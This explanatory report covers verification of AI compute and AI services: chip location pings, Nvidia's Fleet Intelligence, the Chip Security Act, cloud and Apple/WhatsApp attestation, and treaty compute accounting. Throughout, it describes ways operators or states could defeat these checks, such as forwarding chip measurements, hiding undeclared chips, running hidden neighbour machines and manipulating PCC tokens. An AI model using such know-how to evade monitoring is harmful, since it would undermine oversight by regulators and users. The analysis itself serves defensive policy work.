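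CSET argues that a third party certified by BIS should run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the reports, to avoid conflicts of interest. The distance formula gives the chip's distance from the landmark, so whoever controls the landmark can defeat the check by moving it or misreporting its clock. An operator that ran its own landmark would supply the evidence from both the chip and the landmark. A chip maker has less reason to cheat, but it earns money from every sale, including sales to resellers that a strict check might expose.

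### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In a 30 November 2026 press release, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits and already covers over 100,000 of its data-centre chips. Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

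As Voltgrid News points out, the release doesn't give a start date, a list of chip models or the total number of chips in use, so readers can't tell what share of that total the 100,000 represents. The estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 is several times larger than 100,000.

According to Nvidia's May 2026 technical introduction to the tool, the operator installs a program, called an agent, on its own servers, and the agent sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service. On the two newest generations of chip, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the agent also collects signed measurements of each chip's firmware and configuration, which Nvidia's verification service checks daily or on demand. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, gets the monitoring but not this attestation.

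Shao (2026), a law-review note on tracking chips, divides location methods into asset-reported, topology-based and delay-based ones. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence seems to combine asset reports with some timing. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* says Fleet Intelligence estimates location from server telemetry and communications latency. Nvidia's introduction to it describes grouping servers by the site where the operator enrolled them, but not a timed reply that the chip signs.

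| What the service receives | Where it comes from | Does the chip sign it? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and configuration | The chip | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| Temperature, power use, workload and errors | The operator's server, through the agent | No |
| The site to which a server belongs | The operator's enrolment | No |
| Communications latency | Timing of network messages | Only if the timed message carries the chip's signature |

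The last row largely determines how much Fleet Intelligence adds to O's word about country C. If the agent answers the timing messages, they show only that the computer running the agent is nearby. O could leave that computer in C and move the chips abroad. The daily firmware check might not catch this, because O could forward the chips' signed measurements over the internet. Nvidia would have to time that exchange to the millisecond too. If the chip itself signs the timed reply, O would have to steal the chip's key to fake the reply.

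Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so operators worried about surveillance can check what it collects. But a regulator can't tell from the published code whether an operator is running an unaltered copy, because the chip measures its own firmware and not the server's software, which includes the agent.

Nvidia makes the chips, certifies their keys, supplies the expected measurements, runs the verification service and profits from the sales. CSET's proposal for a third party would separate at least some of these roles. Even without that separation, once a neocloud has enrolled its chips, the requirement gives Nvidia and BIS a lead when a chip stops reporting, whereas before nobody would have noticed. The tool is free, and Martin quotes a reseller with a hub in Malaysia who would gladly adopt it if it helped customers get approval to buy chips.

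### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn some of this into law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a group including Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a matching bill in the House. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft lets companies track chips through facility inspections, company attestations or pings.

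These options provide very different levels of assurance. "Attestation" here means only a signed statement, so a company would comply by declaring where its chips are. A declaration may help prosecutors later, but the company could sign the same one just as easily if the chips were in Shenzhen. A ping signed by the chip is much harder to fake. An inspection shows where the chips were on the day the inspector came.

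Rehman (2026) found in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March 2026 requires only one mechanism, which the Commerce Department would choose. Rehman mainly objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, so owners could move chips into or out of a building before inspectors arrive. This version gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement, while Transformer reported 180 days for the original.

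The bill's supporters tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December. Five days later, a senior House Republican released the defence bill's text. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips. It would also make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips, a gap that location checks cannot close. The House could vote as early as that week.

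Supporters argue that the technology exists and places little burden on honest owners. Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended software that would let owners prove that their chips are not in China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds to fears of remote shutdown by quoting the bill, which says it may not be interpreted as requiring a kill switch or geofencing. The group also notes that audits would be available for data centres with no internet connection.

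The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In a July 2025 letter, the association and other industry groups had asked for a full technical review first and warned that the rules might cost too much without achieving their purpose. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", but they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

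The H100 demonstration makes "infeasible" hard to defend for the basic method. "Untested" is fairer for a network covering hundreds of thousands of chips, some of whose owners are trying to evade it. CSET also gives some support to the warning about purpose, since it favours pings but expects them mainly to generate leads. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether controls built into chips can replace enforcement by institutions. CSET's plan suggests they can't, because it needs inspectors to follow up the leads, and Transformer describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained.

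After the bill appeared, Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia responded that they contained no kill switches or backdoors. Ping-based verification doesn't need a kill switch or a backdoor, and it reveals only the chip's rough location, not the data it is processing. But a foreign buyer has to trust the chip maker's claim that the firmware does nothing else.

Opponents in the United States worry that such buyers will turn to Chinese suppliers like Huawei. That would undercut one of the bill's stated aims. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, offered for an earlier defence bill, says that American technology should be the foundation of the world's AI systems. Transformer judged in 2025 that Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale, which limits how many customers could switch.

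A foreign government could depend less on Washington by running its own landmark servers. It would then control their clocks and know their locations, and it could check O's claim about country C without asking BIS. It would still depend on an American company's certificate to show that the key used to answer its pings belonged to a real chip.

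## What cloud and AI services in use let outsiders check

Few relying parties will run their own landmark servers. A hospital or a phone user normally gets whatever evidence the service provider offers, and often has to check it with the provider's tools.

### Google Cloud, Azure and AWS

Suppose O rents its servers from a large cloud company instead of owning them. Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services (AWS) all offer machines that produce attestation evidence. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares the three, and with some later additions the comparison looks like this:

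| What a customer can verify | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure | AWS Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine hardware | Yes, from Intel's or AMD's signature | Yes, from the same signatures | Only on AWS's signature |
| Software identity | Google's firmware and the customer's own system | Microsoft's layer from the hardware, the customer's system from a virtual TPM | The customer's own image |
| Readable, reproducible source for the provider's layer | No, only compiled firmware | Readable but not reproducible | Yes for virtual-machine firmware |
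| Provider's signature that the machine is in its facility | Only in one product; otherwise a registry record | Yes | Yes |

Google's evidence is the easiest to check without the provider's help, because its Intel machines pass on Intel's standard quote unchanged. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security firm CENSUS describes testing one of these machines with an H100 accelerator. It built its own system image, calculated one of the startup measurements in advance and found the same value in the live quote. It also matched the hash of Google's firmware, using a tool supplied by Google, but found the firmware's source code partly opaque. On AMD machines, the hardware vouches for less of the system. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, AMD's chip signs the evidence about the hardware and firmware, while a virtual TPM managed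 by Google provides the evidence about the bootloader and kernel.

Azure puts a layer of Microsoft software, called a paravisor, inside the protected machine and underneath the customer's operating system. The processor measures the paravisor, which runs a virtual TPM that measures what the customer loads. Microsoft has published the paravisor's source, but outsiders can't reproduce the measured hash by building it, so they can't tell whether that source is what's running.

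Nitro is simpler because AWS signs one document that contains the measurements, and the same signature shows that the machine belongs to AWS. But Nitro relies on AWS's own isolation software and does not encrypt memory, so it offers no protection against an AWS insider with physical access.

The essay concludes, with good reason, that with all three companies "you trust the operator". An outsider would have to reverse-engineer Google's firmware to learn what it does. Google's servers also give each virtual machine a set of tables describing its hardware, and these tables can contain small programs that the machine's kernel runs with full access to memory. Google publishes no signed reference values for the tables, so a customer can't tell a harmless set from a malicious one.

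The essay goes too far, though, when it adds that none of the three lets a customer independently verify what is running. CENSUS did verify part of it, the software CENSUS had loaded itself. If O rented from Google, the hospital could check O's software in the same way. It would have to trust Google for the layers underneath, but that is still better than trusting O for everything.

### What Google has changed

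Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes two checks on where a quote came from. A tool reads the chip's identifier from Intel's certificate and looks it up in a public registry of Google's machines. A computer in a basement would have no entry there, so the essay's complaint that nothing distinguishes a quote made in a basement from one made in Google's data centre is now out of date. The tool also compares a value in the quote with a hash of the customer's project number, zone and machine number, so a quote from another customer's machine fails.

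The registry record is weaker than a signed custody endorsement. Google's instructions have the customer download the record from Google's storage service and mention no signature on it. If Google later changed the record, the customer would have trouble proving what it used to contain. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets out Intel's format for owner-signed endorsements, which would solve that problem.

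Google's sample record also gives a location, "us-central1", one of Google's American regions. A record like this would give the hospital the word of a company other than O for a claim about country C, but nobody has measured the location.

Google also lets customers use an outside verifier for Confidential Space, its product for running sensitive software in containers. Google Cloud's own verification service compares evidence with reference values and policies that Google maintains. Since June 2026, customers can have Intel's service check the evidence before they release their encryption keys, as Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI*.

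Neither change lets anyone read the firmware's source or check the hardware tables, so a customer who fears an attack by Google itself gains little from them.

There has been little demand for anything stronger. *Move fast, make shit*, a 2025 essay by an engineer who was then working on confidential computing at Google, reports that Azure once let some customers supply their own firmware. This would have removed most of the problem, but too few of those customers wanted to maintain the firmware. The engineer estimated that such an option would cost at least $20 million to build, plus at least $1 million a year.

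### How Apple's Private Cloud Compute works

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for its phones and computers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* commits the company to letting researchers confirm that the software in its data centres is the software they have inspected. The system works like this:

1. Before a server leaves the factory, Apple takes high-resolution images of its components, seals it and activates a tamper switch. Several Apple teams check it again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Apple then issues a certificate for the server's keys.
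2. Apple puts the measurements of every production release in a public log, from which it can't remove an entry without detection.
3. When a user makes a request, Apple's load balancer offers the phone a small group of servers. It doesn't know who is asking, because the request carries an anonymous credential and passes through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address.
4. The phone checks the servers' certificates and attestation. It encrypts the request so that only servers whose measurements match the log can read it. If none match, it doesn't send the data.
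5. The server answers and deletes the request. Staff have no way to log in to it remotely, and each restart makes anything left on its disk unreadable.

The user's own device runs the check at step 4, and the check takes effect without anyone reading a report. A hospital that received quotes from O would have to build an equivalent check itself.

Step 3 deals with an attack that *Move fast, make shit* describes, in which a cloud company extracts the secrets of just one machine and then sends a chosen customer's work to it. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models, but Apple assumes that a sophisticated attacker might get into a few servers. Its design is meant to limit such an attacker to seeing a small, random share of requests and to prevent them from picking out a particular person's.

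Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains that researchers can download the compiled software for each release and run it on a Mac in a simulated server. Apple has also released the source code of some security-critical parts. It pays up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs an outsider's code with full permissions, and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code from a privileged position on the network.

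In June 2026 Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres, using Intel processors, Nvidia accelerators and Google's own security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that for any component that could leak user data, attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent companies. An attacker who had stolen an Intel key, as in TEE.fail, would also need to defeat the other company's hardware. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections during the summer. It promised researchers access to live servers in a research mode.

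The arrangement also separates custody of the machines, which Google has, from control of the software, which Apple has. Lugani and Narjala add that the two companies built an open-source version of the host software for this purpose. *Move fast, make shit* had said that no cloud company would publish its host software for competitors to copy, but Apple presumably has more leverage over a cloud company than a hospital does.

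### What still depends on Apple

Apple approves every PCC release, wherever the servers are. It also writes the phone software that does the checking, so a user who distrusts Apple altogether gains little. On its own servers, Apple also makes the chips and certifies their keys.

The public log is more useful against a secret version of the software made for one person. If a government ordered Apple to run such a version, Apple would have to put that version's measurement in the log, which anyone can read, or change the software on the target's phone. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days after a release enters the log to publish the software, so a release could handle requests for weeks before researchers could inspect it. *Move fast, make shit* recommends that companies post the compiled software at least two weeks before they deploy it.

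In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) test what a program listed in such a log can still do. Their subject is a newer Apple service that uses PCC to turn raw camera data into authenticated photographs, but they ran the test as a simulation on ordinary containers. They ran two programs on 27 photographs, both with valid attestation and an entry in the log. The programs returned byte-for-byte identical images, but one also kept about 48 kilobytes of data of the kind used to train a model. From that data, the researchers could reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version of the photograph almost perfectly.

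The simulation shows that a phone can't find extra code that keeps data by checking attestation and the log, so somebody has to read the software. A researcher could have found the code this way, because the log contained the program that kept the data. The simulation left out Apple's disk erasure and its limits on what leaves a server, and it doesn't show that Apple keeps any data.

Reading it is hard work. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, point out that outsiders can't rebuild Apple's software from source and that the compiled files lack the labels that make such code easier to follow. The researchers reverse-engineered the software on Macs and an iPhone and confirmed that it does use the PCC protocol. They then altered the tokens with which a device shows that it may use the service:

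| What they did | What Apple's documents or source code implied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Used tokens from a different Mac | The service checks that the two kinds of token belong together | It accepted mismatched tokens |
| Reused a one-time token | Each token works once | It worked two to five times |
| Blanked the signature on the long-term token | The published source code checks it | The service accepted the token |

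None of these flaws gave the researchers another user's data, but they show that the live service didn't do everything Apple had said it did. Its servers kept passing attestation, and the evidence correctly identified the software they ran. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but did not change the checks.

### WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta says a similar design lets an AI model summarise WhatsApp messages without Meta being able to read them. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the app gets an anonymous credential, connects through an outside relay and sets up an encrypted connection to a TEE after checking its measurements. Fastly runs the relay, and Cloudflare keeps the log of approved software and of hashes of the model's instructions, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), one of two outside audits.

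Having Cloudflare keep the log is an advantage over having Meta keep it, because Meta would need Cloudflare's help to show different users different versions. The connection uses RA-TLS, the design in which Sardar and colleagues found the diversion attack.

NCC Group made 21 findings. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* describes three of the more serious ones, all of which Meta fixed during the audit:

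- The app didn't check how recent the log's proofs were, so an attacker could have gone on running an old version with known flaws.
- The app got some of its encryption keys directly from Meta, which could have given a chosen user a different key and so singled that user out.
- The protected machines switched on network connections they didn't need, through which data could have leaked.

The other auditor, the security firm Trail of Bits, spent 12 weeks on its review and found 28 issues, eight of them high severity. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists the attestation's lack of a freshness guarantee among those eight. So both firms found that old evidence could pass for new, which nonces exist to prevent. Trail of Bits says in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that several of the flaws broke WhatsApp's privacy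 model and that Meta has patched them all.

A user's app could not have found these flaws, because some of them were in the app's own checks. The auditors found them before launch because Meta had given them access. NCC Group (2025) worked mainly from source code and retested the fixes. The audits were therefore very valuable, but each reviewed only one version, so a user who relies on them also relies on the log to show that later versions haven't undone the fixes.

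### Services that rest more heavily on the provider

Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs its Gemini models on Google's own chips and in its own data centres. NCC Group audited this service too. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) quotes NCC Group's conclusion that Google had robustly limited the risk of exposing users' data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". The auditors expected the service to protect users well against malicious insiders.

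This guarantee is useful to someone worried about a rogue engineer but offers almost nothing to someone worried about Google itself. Google calls the outside audit a foundational step and says it plans to add more transparency and attestation so that others can verify more.

A smaller provider, kvant, has thought harder than most about the verifier. kvant's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) goes through what a dishonest administrator might try:

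1. The administrator tries to run a command inside the protected machine, but a policy in the machine refuses it.
2. He edits the policy. The policy's hash is part of the launch measurement, so the measurement no longer matches and the verifier withholds the secrets that the workload needs.
3. He substitutes an altered program, and the machine rejects it because it lacks the right signature.
4. He tries to intercept the traffic, which stays encrypted until it is inside the machine.

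To stop an administrator from tampering with the verifier, kvant runs it inside another protected machine, an IBM system. This is a sound defence against one administrator, but kvant still runs the workload's hardware and the verifier, and maintains the reference values. The company could approve a program that copied customers' data by adding the program's hash to the reference values, and every check would pass. The post tells customers that they can verify the system themselves, but it doesn't describe how a customer would choose a different verifier or set its own reference values.

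### Whether anyone checks

Nobody seems to have measured how often customers verify attestation evidence, or how often their software skips some of the checks. The little data available suggests that many customers would find verification difficult. In an IDC survey from December 2025, 84% of IT leaders called validating attestation their top challenge in adopting confidential computing.

Customers can also easily check less than they think. *Move fast, make shit* reported in 2025 that Intel's verification service confirmed that a quote was genuine and that the protection software was up to date, but didn't check the measurements of the customer's software. Microsoft's service passed on the measurements, but the customer had to compare them with reference values. A customer who only looked for a valid result would have learned that some program was running on genuine hardware, but not which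 one. CENSUS likewise advises customers to check the measurements themselves instead of relying on the service's result.

Automated checks can have the same weakness. The company Automata supplies verification code that runs on 11 blockchain networks. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, this code accepted TEE.fail's forged quote. Some projects that use the code add their own checks, such as a list of approved software. Verifiers can also be slow to react. In 2022, machines with flaws in Intel's SGX were still passing attestation as trusted months after researchers had disclosed the flaws.

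Apple's and Meta's services do better on this point because the app checks the attestation every time, even if the user has never heard of it. The WhatsApp audits show that an automatic check can still be incomplete, and any gap in it affects every user.

In the earlier deterrence example, hardware evidence was enough to deter O even without a signature. If customers checked that evidence only half the time, the chance of detection would fall from 0.3 to 0.2 and the expected penalty would be

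$$0.2 \times 0.5 \times 100 = 10$$

That only equals what O would gain by lying. With a signature the figure would be 19, so O would still be deterred.

None of these audits and studies reports a case in which attestation exposed an operator's false claim about a live service, so nobody can yet cite a record of such cases as a reason to trust the technology. The problems that came to light were found by auditors who read source code or by researchers who reverse-engineered software and sent it altered requests. The lack of cases might mean that operators who offer attestation are honest, that the prospect of a failed check keeps them honest, or that few people are looking.

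### Where outsiders gained a real check

Apple and Meta, apparently unlike kvant, gave users a check that runs on the user's side of the connection and stops data from leaving if the check fails. It compares the service's software with a list of approved software that is the same for everyone, so a company that wants to cheat one user has to do so in public or tamper with that user's app.

The list's value depends on how well the software on it is inspected. Apple gives any researcher PCC's compiled software, while Meta's users depend more on two audits that Meta arranged. Apple's method is better in principle because Apple doesn't choose who inspects the software. But the auditors who had Meta's source code found more serious flaws than the researchers who had to reverse-engineer Apple's software. The comparison isn't fair, since the auditors were also examining a service that hadn't launched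 yet. An operator could both release its compiled software to any researcher and give auditors its source code.

O could copy most of this without Apple's resources. It could rent servers from a cloud company that has no stake in which model it runs, publish the software around model M and filter F so that others can rebuild it, and have an outside company keep its list of releases. The hospital's own software would check each server before sending it a record. O would then need the cloud company's help, a flaw in the hardware or a hidden fault in the published code to deceive the hospital about M. If O instead ran the servers and the verifier and chose the reference values, the hospital would have little more than O's word.

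Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in PCC, which is the closest these services come to giving a regulator a count of machines. Apple can add entries but can't change existing ones without detection, so the ledger could help a regulator notice if a machine disappeared from the fleet. It wouldn't reveal machines Apple never listed.

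## Proposals for operators that are rival states or armed forces

A company that lies about its servers can lose customers or end up in court, but a government relying on a rival state's claims can't count on either penalty. In the earlier deterrence example, a signature had almost no effect when the penalty was near zero, so any assurance between rival states has to come from the evidence itself. A few researchers have worked out what that evidence might look like. Their conclusions rest on analysis and expert judgement, because most of the equipment doesn't exist yet and nobody has tested it on a government that wanted to cheat.

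Suppose that O belongs to a state that has signed a treaty against training AI models with more than a certain number of floating-point operations. These are the single arithmetic steps that AI chips perform, and they measure the amount of computation used. The relying party is another government that signed the treaty.

### A sealed processor beside every chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second computer, the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the chip and the outside world, so it can read everything that goes in or out. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, a separate mechanism wipes the secret keys and can also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The design would be open source so that rival governments could inspect it. The enclosure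 would have to withstand a determined state, which Intel's and AMD's TEEs are not designed to do.

The proposal is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, because the processor is programmable. Owners could use the processor only to prove facts about their chips, or states could load rules into it, such as a limit on the size of training runs, and the chip would block any work that broke them. Petrie and colleagues point out that the version without enforcement gives governments no new coercive power, which probably makes it easier to agree to.

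A proof starts with receipts:

1. A chip carries out part of a job. Its guarantee processor records which data went in, what came out and how many operations the work took, and signs the record.
2. When the result moves to another chip, the receipt goes with it.
3. The guarantee processors add the receipts together. If chips A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z operations to a model, the combined receipt gives the total.
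4. The processors can then reduce the total to a statement such as "this model took fewer than L operations", and the other government sees only that.

The same method could show that safeguards were on when a model answered, which is what O claimed about filter F. The receipts would also cover the accelerator, which Tsyrulnikov's draft format for inference receipts leaves out. A laboratory could still do much of the computation elsewhere and bring in the result disguised as training data, an open problem that Petrie and colleagues think is probably solvable.

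### Adding up the receipts

Receipts show what O ran, but the other government mostly wants to know what O didn't run. Compute accounting tries to answer this by comparing the total on the receipts with everything the chips could have done. Suppose O declares 10,000 chips. Over 30 days they have

$$10{,}000 \times 24 \times 30 = 7.2 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

O produces receipts for permitted work that took 6.9 million chip-hours. That leaves 300,000 chip-hours unaccounted for, about 4% of the total and as much as 417 chips could do in the month. If the chips were idle for those hours, their guarantee processors could sign a record of that too, which would close the gap. Otherwise the other government knows how much work O might have hidden but not what it was.

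A gap of 4% may already be too large. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, assumes that a chip performs $10^{15}$ operations a second. At that speed, the missing hours come to

$$300{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 10^{15} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

This is slightly above the $10^{24}$ limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. A smaller leak would take longer to reach the limit. Gloria Z calculates that 1% of 10,000 chips would reach it in about 100 days. A verifier would therefore have to add up the gaps from month to month instead of dismissing each one as a rounding error.

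Chip-hours are also a crude unit. O could declare that a permitted job took 100 chip-hours when it took 90, and use the other 10 for something else. A guarantee processor would catch this because it counts the operations itself. Without one, the verifier would have to estimate how fast the job should have run, or repeat a random sample of jobs.

The sum can't detect work on undeclared chips. Suppose O has 12,000 chips but declares only 10,000. It runs only permitted work on the declared chips and produces receipts for all 7.2 million hours, so the account balances exactly. The other 2,000 chips provide 1.44 million chip-hours a month, enough for about $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations. O can hide this work without forging a receipt or stealing a key because it chooses which chips to declare, just as an operator with one attested server and forty others chooses which server to show. Location pings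 don't help, because a hidden chip needn't answer them.

The total therefore has to come from somebody other than O. Petrie and colleagues suggest monitoring the factories that make advanced chips and registering every powerful chip in an international database. They also want inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary espionage. Even then, they expect these measures to govern only the projects that need the most computation, because some older or consumer chips will always go uncounted. A state that can make its own chips could also leave the agreement gradually by producing unsealed ones.

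The evidence doesn't have to be perfect for an agreement to last. Petrie and colleagues report a simple game-theoretic model in which states keep to the agreement under three conditions. They would catch a cheat early enough to hold its chance of winning the AI race to 75% or less. They also put the risk of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race at 10% or more, and value winning at less than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. A rough check supports these figures. If the existing balance is worth 1, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0, cheating at those thresholds is worth

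$$0.75 \times 0.90 \times 1.5 \approx 1.01$$

which is about the same as complying. On this model, speed matters a great deal, because proof that arrives after O has finished training its forbidden model may be too late to deter it.

### Six layers of verification

Since no single device can do all this, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, looked for ways to combine several. They drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and considered only activities that use thousands of chips for months. They divide the problem into declared and undeclared work. For declared work, the verifier has to establish that a state really ran what it reported, and that what it ran obeys the rules. For undeclared work, it has to account for all the time on known data centres and look for hidden ones. They propose six layers of verification:

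| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in AI chips | The chips record traces of their own work | The supplier may be untrustworthy, and older chips may need replacing |
| 2. Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| 3. Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total activity, and trusted computers repeat some of the declared work | The analysis methods have unsolved problems |
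| 4. Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| 5. Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | People may lie successfully |
| 6. National intelligence | Human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Hardware-backed workload certificates belong to the first layer. A chip that has verified its own startup software signs a record of the code, model and data it used, so the certificate closely resembles O's attested claim about model M. Baker and colleagues list as a serious open problem that the verifier has to work out what the code did even if O wrote it to mislead. They put flexHEGs in the second layer because the guarantee processor monitors the traffic around the chip.

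The last three layers don't depend on chips and could start with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the first three until research has advanced considerably. A whistleblower can also report a data centre that appears on no list.

In principle, any one layer could verify compliance, with the others as backup. If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation and the layers failed independently, a violation would escape all six 1.6% of the time and the three human layers alone 12.5% of the time. These figures are illustrative, and real failures would probably be correlated. For example, if O entrusted its secret project to thirty loyal engineers, whistleblowing and interviews would probably both fail.

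### Gloria Z's case for trusted hardware

Gloria Z wrote the essay during a MIRI fellowship, and its conclusions are not necessarily MIRI's. The essay argues that a state could monitor AI systems for dangerous use without reading everybody's conversations. Services such as Apple's already let a phone check a server's software before sending any data. A treaty inspector could make the same check without seeing users' prompts, provided the approved software sends every request through access controls, a safety filter and an audit log. The same method could show citizens that their government isn't using AI to spy on them.

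Much of this argument is economic. Companies are building TEEs into AI products because customers want privacy, so treaty verification could use equipment that already exists. Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer would require less trust in hardware, but generating them slows the model down by several orders of magnitude.

Gloria Z is also frank about what goes wrong when the customer's check becomes an inspector's:

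- The state under inspection owns the building, so it can attack the chips physically. Gloria Z considers key extraction a relatively easy route for a state.
- A chip maker that can certify keys can produce valid evidence for a machine that doesn't exist. A treaty probably couldn't rely only on chip makers from one country.
- The measurements may leave out a setting that changes what the software does.
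- The attested virtual machine may have a neighbour. The software that manages the server can start a second protected machine for forbidden work, and neither machine can see into the other.

The last of these is difficult because the isolation that protects users' privacy also hides the second machine. Measuring the building's power use and network traffic might reveal it. An inspector could also demand a calculation that needs the declared model's weights, with a deadline so short that a chip could meet it only if the weights were already in its fast memory. Gloria Z nevertheless finds no settled design for proving that a state has declared everything.

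The essay ends optimistically, arguing that the security flaws are fixable and that openly published chip designs would reduce the dependence on manufacturers. The commercial argument is limited, though. Gloria Z concedes that a company gains little by making its product secure against a hostile state, which is the protection a treaty would need most.

### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

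A company that supplies AI to an army can be in much the same position as a government relying on a rival. Anthropic supplied Claude Gov, a version of its Claude model, to the US Department of Defense (called the Department of War in the court papers). The terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but insisted on those two. In February 2026 it refused a final demand, and the Department then declared the company a supply chain risk and began removing Claude from its systems.

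The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how little Anthropic could have checked about the Department's use of its models. Its restrictions on that use were "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't see the Department's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Department had it. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. Even if the Department had accepted the restrictions, Anthropic would have had to take the Department's word that it was obeying them.

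The Department distrusted Anthropic in turn. On 17 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael declared it reasonably likely that the company would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in new versions, and the government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The judge said this left trust as the only factor specific to Anthropic, and on 27 August the court ruled the designation unlawful.

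A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a broader law. Anthropic had assured the court that it has no remote kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Department can't rely on systems "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberate subversion and not a contractor's open insistence on its terms. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued in November that the full court would probably agree to one.

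### OpenAI's terms for classified use

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. The terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) restrict its models to the cloud and exclude "edge devices", which would include a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI runs the safety software and can update it, and OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the Department. The company says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, which include mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The contract otherwise permits all lawful purposes, and OpenAI can terminate it if the Department breaks it.

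By this account, OpenAI runs the safety software itself, which gives it evidence Anthropic never had and more power over a working system. A company that can update the filters could make the model refuse requests in the middle of an operation, which is close to what Michael had feared from Anthropic. The Department accepted this from OpenAI but excluded Anthropic, which had no such control, so technical control alone doesn't seem to have decided which vendor the Department trusted.

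### What an attested claim could have settled

Attestation could have shown Anthropic that the Department was running an agreed version of Claude behind an agreed filter. It would have helped much less with the two disputed restrictions, because they concern what people do with the answers. Petrie and colleagues make this point about computer security, where a chip can't detect whether somebody is looking for a flaw to repair it or to exploit it. Similarly, a request to summarise a thousand private messages looks the same whether or not the agency has a warrant. A log could include a human officer's signed approval for each strike, but it couldn't show that the officer had thought about it. The Department would also have had to consent to the monitoring, and it had refused even a written restriction.

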